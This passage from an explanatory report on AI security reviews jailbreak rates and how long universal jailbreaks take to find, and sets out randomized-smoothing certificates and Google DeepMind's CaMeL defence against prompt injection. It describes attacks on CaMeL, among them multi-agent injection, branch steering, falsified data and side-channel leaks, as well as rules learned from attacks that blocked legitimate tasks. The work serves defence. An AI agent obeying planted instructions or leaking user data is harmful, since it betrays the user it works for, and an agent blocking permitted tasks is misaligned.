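| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The method helped greatly on DeepSeek V4 Flash, but on the other two models, which were already harder to attack, it was often only slightly better than the best static defence. General rules were important here too. On DeepSeek, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 42% of the time when the agent could only look up records of earlier successful attacks. Turning the records into rules reduced this to 28%, and organising the rules reduced it to 18%.

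In a separate test on GLM-5.2, much of the benefit came from the first 100 requests. X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of harmful requests without a defence, 13.4% when the agent stopped learning after those 100, and 9.4% when it kept learning. These conditions suit a learning defence, because the same program attacks throughout and the requests all come from one benchmark. Le and colleagues could better show whether written rules are the best way to learn from attacks by comparing the agent with a classifier retrained on the same ones.

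Each attacker had a fixed number of attempts per request and used them to get that request past the current version of the agent. Neither adapted to the way the agent learns. An attacker that did could send requests that the judge will consider harmful but that resemble those of honest users, so that the agent writes rules against honest users. Spammers can poison a spam filter's training data in a similar way.

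A mild version of this happened by accident in the experiments. Some legitimate tasks involved steps that looked harmful by themselves, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge flagged them, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. On one benchmark of harmless tasks, the agent scored 66.9% without rules, 64.7% with a fixed set of rules it had learned from attacks, and 63.1% when it kept learning new rules during the harmless tasks.

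The agent learns only from what the judge flags, so an attacker could also look for harmful actions that the judge misses. In the experiments, the judge was the same model as the agent, so a trick that fools one may well fool the other. An attacker could instead practise on a private copy of the agent and use the finished attack only once, so that the agent learns from it too late. Le and colleagues cite research on attackers who plant false experiences in agents that learn, but they did not test their own defence against this kind of attack.

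### Are universal jailbreaks getting harder to find?

To estimate exposure, we also need to know how quickly new attacks appear. The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to answer forbidden questions about biology, and more than seven hours for the later one.

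This is about a 40-fold increase, but the two tests measured different things. The experts broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, whereas they had to invent their own for the later one. Part of the improvement may have come from the later model's developer blocking known attacks. Blocking them still protects against people who can only copy a jailbreak, but the longer time is weaker evidence of how much harder it had become to invent one.

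In the UK AISI tests, which cover models released up to October 2025, the experts found a universal jailbreak for every system. Protection varied by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

In 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. That is slightly less than the seven hours it needed for biology, but subjects other than biology had been much less well protected, so six hours could still be an improvement. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from confirming how well the final version worked.

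OpenAI used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours, equivalent to running one processor for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours, as the security company Penligent reports from OpenAI's safety documentation. These attacks kept working through long tasks and, unlike the ones that reduced Claude's score on the science test, seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

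The best evidence that attacks are getting harder comes from Fable 5. Testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had found no universal jailbreak of it after thousands of hours. But not every new model is this hard to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between leading models. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models robust. In the data from Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. AISI researchers attribute the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

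Even a 40-fold increase in the effort needed to find a jailbreak may not reduce exposure much. Suppose one expert starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the developer finishes each repair, works without a break and always takes the same time to find one. If each repair takes three days, exposure is 99.8% when the expert needs 10 minutes and 91% when the expert needs seven hours. But if all the people with this skill together spend only an hour a day on the model, finding a seven-hour jailbreak takes a week and exposure is 30%. Expert hours are therefore a poor guide to *T* unless we also know how many experts are trying.

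Once someone has an automated tool like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI says works against the best-defended systems, finding the next jailbreak may take a lot of computing power but little of an expert's time.

### Variants that survive and copies that nobody can repair

A repair can stop a reported attack without stopping similar ones. Penligent says OpenAI reproduced and countered the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported for GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. *T* may then be very short, because the attacker already knows which idea works and only has to adapt it.

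Developers seem to be better at stopping fixed tricks than at stopping attackers who adjust. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most of the successful attacks came from programs that kept revising their attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against the tested attacks, but it doesn't show how long someone would need to find a new one.

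Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can't repair the copies people already have. Their owners can also switch off any separate safety classifier and cheaply train the model to stop refusing. For those copies *R* is unlimited, so exposure approaches 100% even if new attacks are rare. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

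Open-weight models also limit how long repairs to closed ones are useful. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight, were about as good at cyberattack tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So even if a developer's repairs completely prevented attackers from using a closed model's new hacking abilities, defenders would gain only a few months' head start.

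An open-weight developer has to put any lasting protection into the model before release. The developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what a jailbreak would reveal. The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that this can remove harmful abilities and preserve useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice.

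## Can a system be designed so that the next attack does little harm?

Developers can depend less on quick repairs if they prove that no attack of a stated kind will succeed, or if they limit what a successful attack can do. Suppose 5% of prompt injections against a shopping agent succeed, and each success costs the user $10,000. The expected loss is $500 per attack. If the agent can't spend more than $100, the expected loss falls to at most $5, even though attacks succeed as often as before.

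### Proving that a small change can't matter

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool, but someone may always find a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no change to the image below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get one for a classifier of any size or design.

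To classify a picture *x*, the defender makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the ordinary classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. A small adversarial change shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of the answers.

Suppose the classifier gives the right class on a share *p* of the noisy copies, where *p* is above one half. The attacker then adds a change *δ* of size ‖*δ*‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Cohen and colleagues show that *p* falls furthest when the classifier's boundary between right and wrong is straight and at right angles to the attacker's change. In that case, only the noise in the direction of the change matters.

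Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If a share *p* of the copies falls on the right side of the boundary, the boundary must be *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from *x*. The attacker moves the picture ‖*δ*‖ closer to it, so the share on the right side becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*).

The right class keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means

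‖*δ*‖ < *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is 0.64. A change of size 0.3 would at worst reduce the majority from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 would reduce it to 50%. Colour values here run from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change of size 0.64 could alter one value by 163 or a hundred values by 16 each.

The defender can't calculate *p* exactly and has to estimate a safe lower limit from samples. If the classifier gets all of 1,000 noisy copies right, and the defender accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, the limit is 0.993 and the radius at *σ* = 0.5 is 1.23. If it gets all of 100,000 copies right, the radius is 1.91. Proving a large radius therefore takes a lot of computing.

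The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly and provably would still label correctly after any change of the given size.

| Noise (*σ*) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Size of change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
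| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Later researchers improved these results by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification, according to *LipNeXt* (2026). Certifying one picture still usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of classifier runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed.

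### What the certificate leaves out

Many changes that people would hardly notice are too large for these certificates to cover. The attacks on chatbots that read pictures usually changed each colour value by up to 8. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing all of them by 8 gives a change with an overall size of 12.2, about 24 times the radius at which the ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the noisy votes alone cannot certify any change beyond their radius, so extending the radius requires a better classifier or more information about the classifier.

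A certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same under any change smaller than the certified radius, but the answer may be wrong. An attacker who makes a large enough change may produce a picture with a large certified radius for the wrong class. The defender therefore can't use the certificate to tell whether someone has already altered the picture.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers designed smoothing for classification. Others have extended it to changes such as rotation. No comparable guarantee exists against jailbreaks in general, because there is no agreed measure of how far one prompt is from another.

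### An agent that plans before it reads

For AI agents, designers can instead restrict what outside material can influence. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models. The privileged model plans the task but never sees outside material, while the quarantined model reads that material but can't act.

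*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with an email task. The user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address from it, and send a fixed reminder to that address.
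2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and marks it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a rule about recipients. If the address belongs to a known contact, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the assistant asks the user.

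Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. The program has no step for forwarding anything, so the instruction has no effect. The email could also trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then try to send the reminder there, but the check in step 4 would stop it. The check would not stop an attacker from substituting the address of another known contact, but the only harm would be a reminder sent to the wrong person. An earlier two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 lacked this check.

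### What the protection costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL against an adaptive attack on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. A language model revised each injection over six rounds, given only how often earlier versions had worked.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
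| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Adapting the attack hardly helped against CaMeL. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate against the filter PIGuard from zero to 28%, but the rate against CaMeL stayed at zero. Six rounds is few, but more might not help much, since no rewording can add a step to a program that the privileged model has already written. The few attacks that succeeded were all in the travel tasks, perhaps because a planted hotel review can change a recommendation without changing any action.

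Suppose 1% of 100,000 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 contain an attack. On these figures, CaMeL would prevent about 13 successful attacks and leave about 30,000 more tasks unfinished. Using CaMeL would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did at least about 2,300 times as much harm as an unfinished task. That may be true for an agent with access to a company's bank account, but probably not for one that books restaurants.

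Other tests also found that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL cut attack success from 28.3% to 0.4% and task completion from 87.0% to 40.4%. The defence that *Kairos* proposes let 1.3% of attacks through and completed 84.6% of the tasks, though its designers ran the comparison themselves. In the *ToolFence* (2026) tests, CaMeL was also much slower than simple filters.

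Tasks fail mainly because the privileged model has to plan for everything in advance. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected result, but CaMeL can only follow the program. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that, on one model, CaMeL usually retrieved the information and then stopped before finishing the user's task. Some of CaMeL's low attack success rate may therefore come from agents doing too little for an attacker to exploit.

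Some requests can't be planned in advance. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page, so the agent has to take its actions from outside material. Without a defence, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of such cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything. The 87.5% figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference is plausible, and it means that a fixed plan is least useful for the requests that most need protection. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers who accept this limit and propose designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

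CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models get better at planning. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without permission checks on industrial maintenance tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Attacks that stay within the plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way round CaMeL in systems where agents delegate tasks to each other. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator passed the summary to a messaging agent. All three agents used CaMeL, but the messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction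 and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The repair is to send instructions and data separately. The messaging agent's privileged model receives only the instruction, while its program handles the data. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. The test was not very demanding, because the attacks were static and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

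In branch steering, the attacker exploits choices that are already in the plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write programs that cover many possibilities. These had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. One branch might tell the agent to click on a cookie notice if one appears. If an attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent will click on it, as its approved plan allows, and open the attacker's website.

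Foerster and colleagues considered checking the screenshot against the web page's underlying code and asking a second model. They designed an attack for each check. One puts the false information into the code as well, and the other uses gradients to alter the advertisement's pixels so that the second model accepts the first model's answer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting which branches an agent may take and what details its actions may contain, by enforcing rules on its network requests. Harm that isn't visible in those requests remains a problem.

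Attackers can also plant false data instead of instructions. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a bill on which the attacker has changed the account number. PIGuard finds nothing that looks like an instruction, and the agent pays the attacker. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested seven defences against attacks that falsify data. Only CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affect which branch a program takes, stopped them all. The others, including CaMeL's normal mode, let through between 22% and 50% of the attacks. The researchers warn that writing complete rules is much harder for real systems than for a benchmark.

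Permissions are often too broad to block a fraudulent payment while allowing a genuine one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a permission system on the assumption that the attacker already controlled the model. In 78% of the remaining failures it analysed, the attacker wanted the same type of action that the user's task required. An agent allowed to pay bills can pay a false one unless the rules also restrict recipients and amounts.

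Some rules concern the order of actions. For example, a security team may require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached the disconnection step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks every path through the program before it starts. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program.

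### Leaks through side channels

A side channel reveals information through an indirect effect of a program. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two side channels in CaMeL. Suppose a program starts with the note "rich" and deletes it if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the deletion never runs, so the interpreter doesn't record that the note depends on the balance. The program can then send the note to an outsider, who learns that the balance is high.

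The second leak comes from restarting programs that fail. An observer who can tell whether a rule blocked an attempt learns the answer to one yes-or-no question, and about 20 answers are enough to identify a number up to a million. The restart software is outside the part of the system that tracks information, so nothing limits the number of questions. But an attacker who controls only an email can't write these programs, and would need the privileged model to produce a suitable one by itself.

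Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that secret data can't affect what an outsider sees, except by changing whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks against it succeeded. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's permission checks off, and CaMeL completed half as many with them on.

These attacks show that CaMeL has not ended the cycle of attack and defence, but it has made the attacker's work harder. An attacker can often get past a filter with new wording, but getting past CaMeL takes a flaw in the design, a plan with a branch the attacker can exploit, or a rule that is too loose.

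### When the user is the attacker

To defend against prompt injection, CaMeL trusts the user's request to define what the agent should do. Keeping outside data away from the plan would not help against a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and the privileged model would turn a harmful request into a harmful plan.

Jailbreaks also often do harm through the answer itself, such as instructions for making a poison, which a rule about recipients or payments can't detect. Developers have to rely on training and safety classifiers to prevent such answers, and no filtering method can guarantee safety for every possible model.

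Permissions can still limit a malicious user if the harm comes from an action the system takes and someone other than the user sets the permissions. OpenAI's attacking model got an AI-run vending machine to sell an expensive item for 50 cents. A line of ordinary code that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the sale regardless of the attacker's messages.

### Attackers outside the threat model

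CaMeL's designers assume that the user's request and some of the agent's tools are trustworthy. An attacker who takes over the user's account can type a request, and one who controls a trusted tool can supply false data that the interpreter won't mark as untrusted.

A model can also give bad advice without breaking any rule. Zhang and colleagues altered product photographs so that a model comparing watches would recommend the one the attacker had chosen. If the user then asks an agent to buy the recommended watch, a permission check has no basis for blocking the purchase, because the user requested it.

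Attackers can also target the people who grant permissions. The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the rules, and that frequent requests for approval tire them. Willison expects many users to end up approving everything. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, approving without looking is right 99.9% of the time, so users will easily get into the habit. Even a careful user who spots 95% of malicious requests has about a 51% chance of approving at least one if they receive 14.

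Asking users for approval less often would help them pay attention, but the rules would then have to allow more actions automatically. Users may also approve a harmful action because they lack the information to recognise it. Someone who has just asked an agent to pay a bill will probably approve a payment to the account printed on it, even if that account belongs to an attacker. A daily spending limit, or a delay during which the user can cancel, would still reduce the loss.
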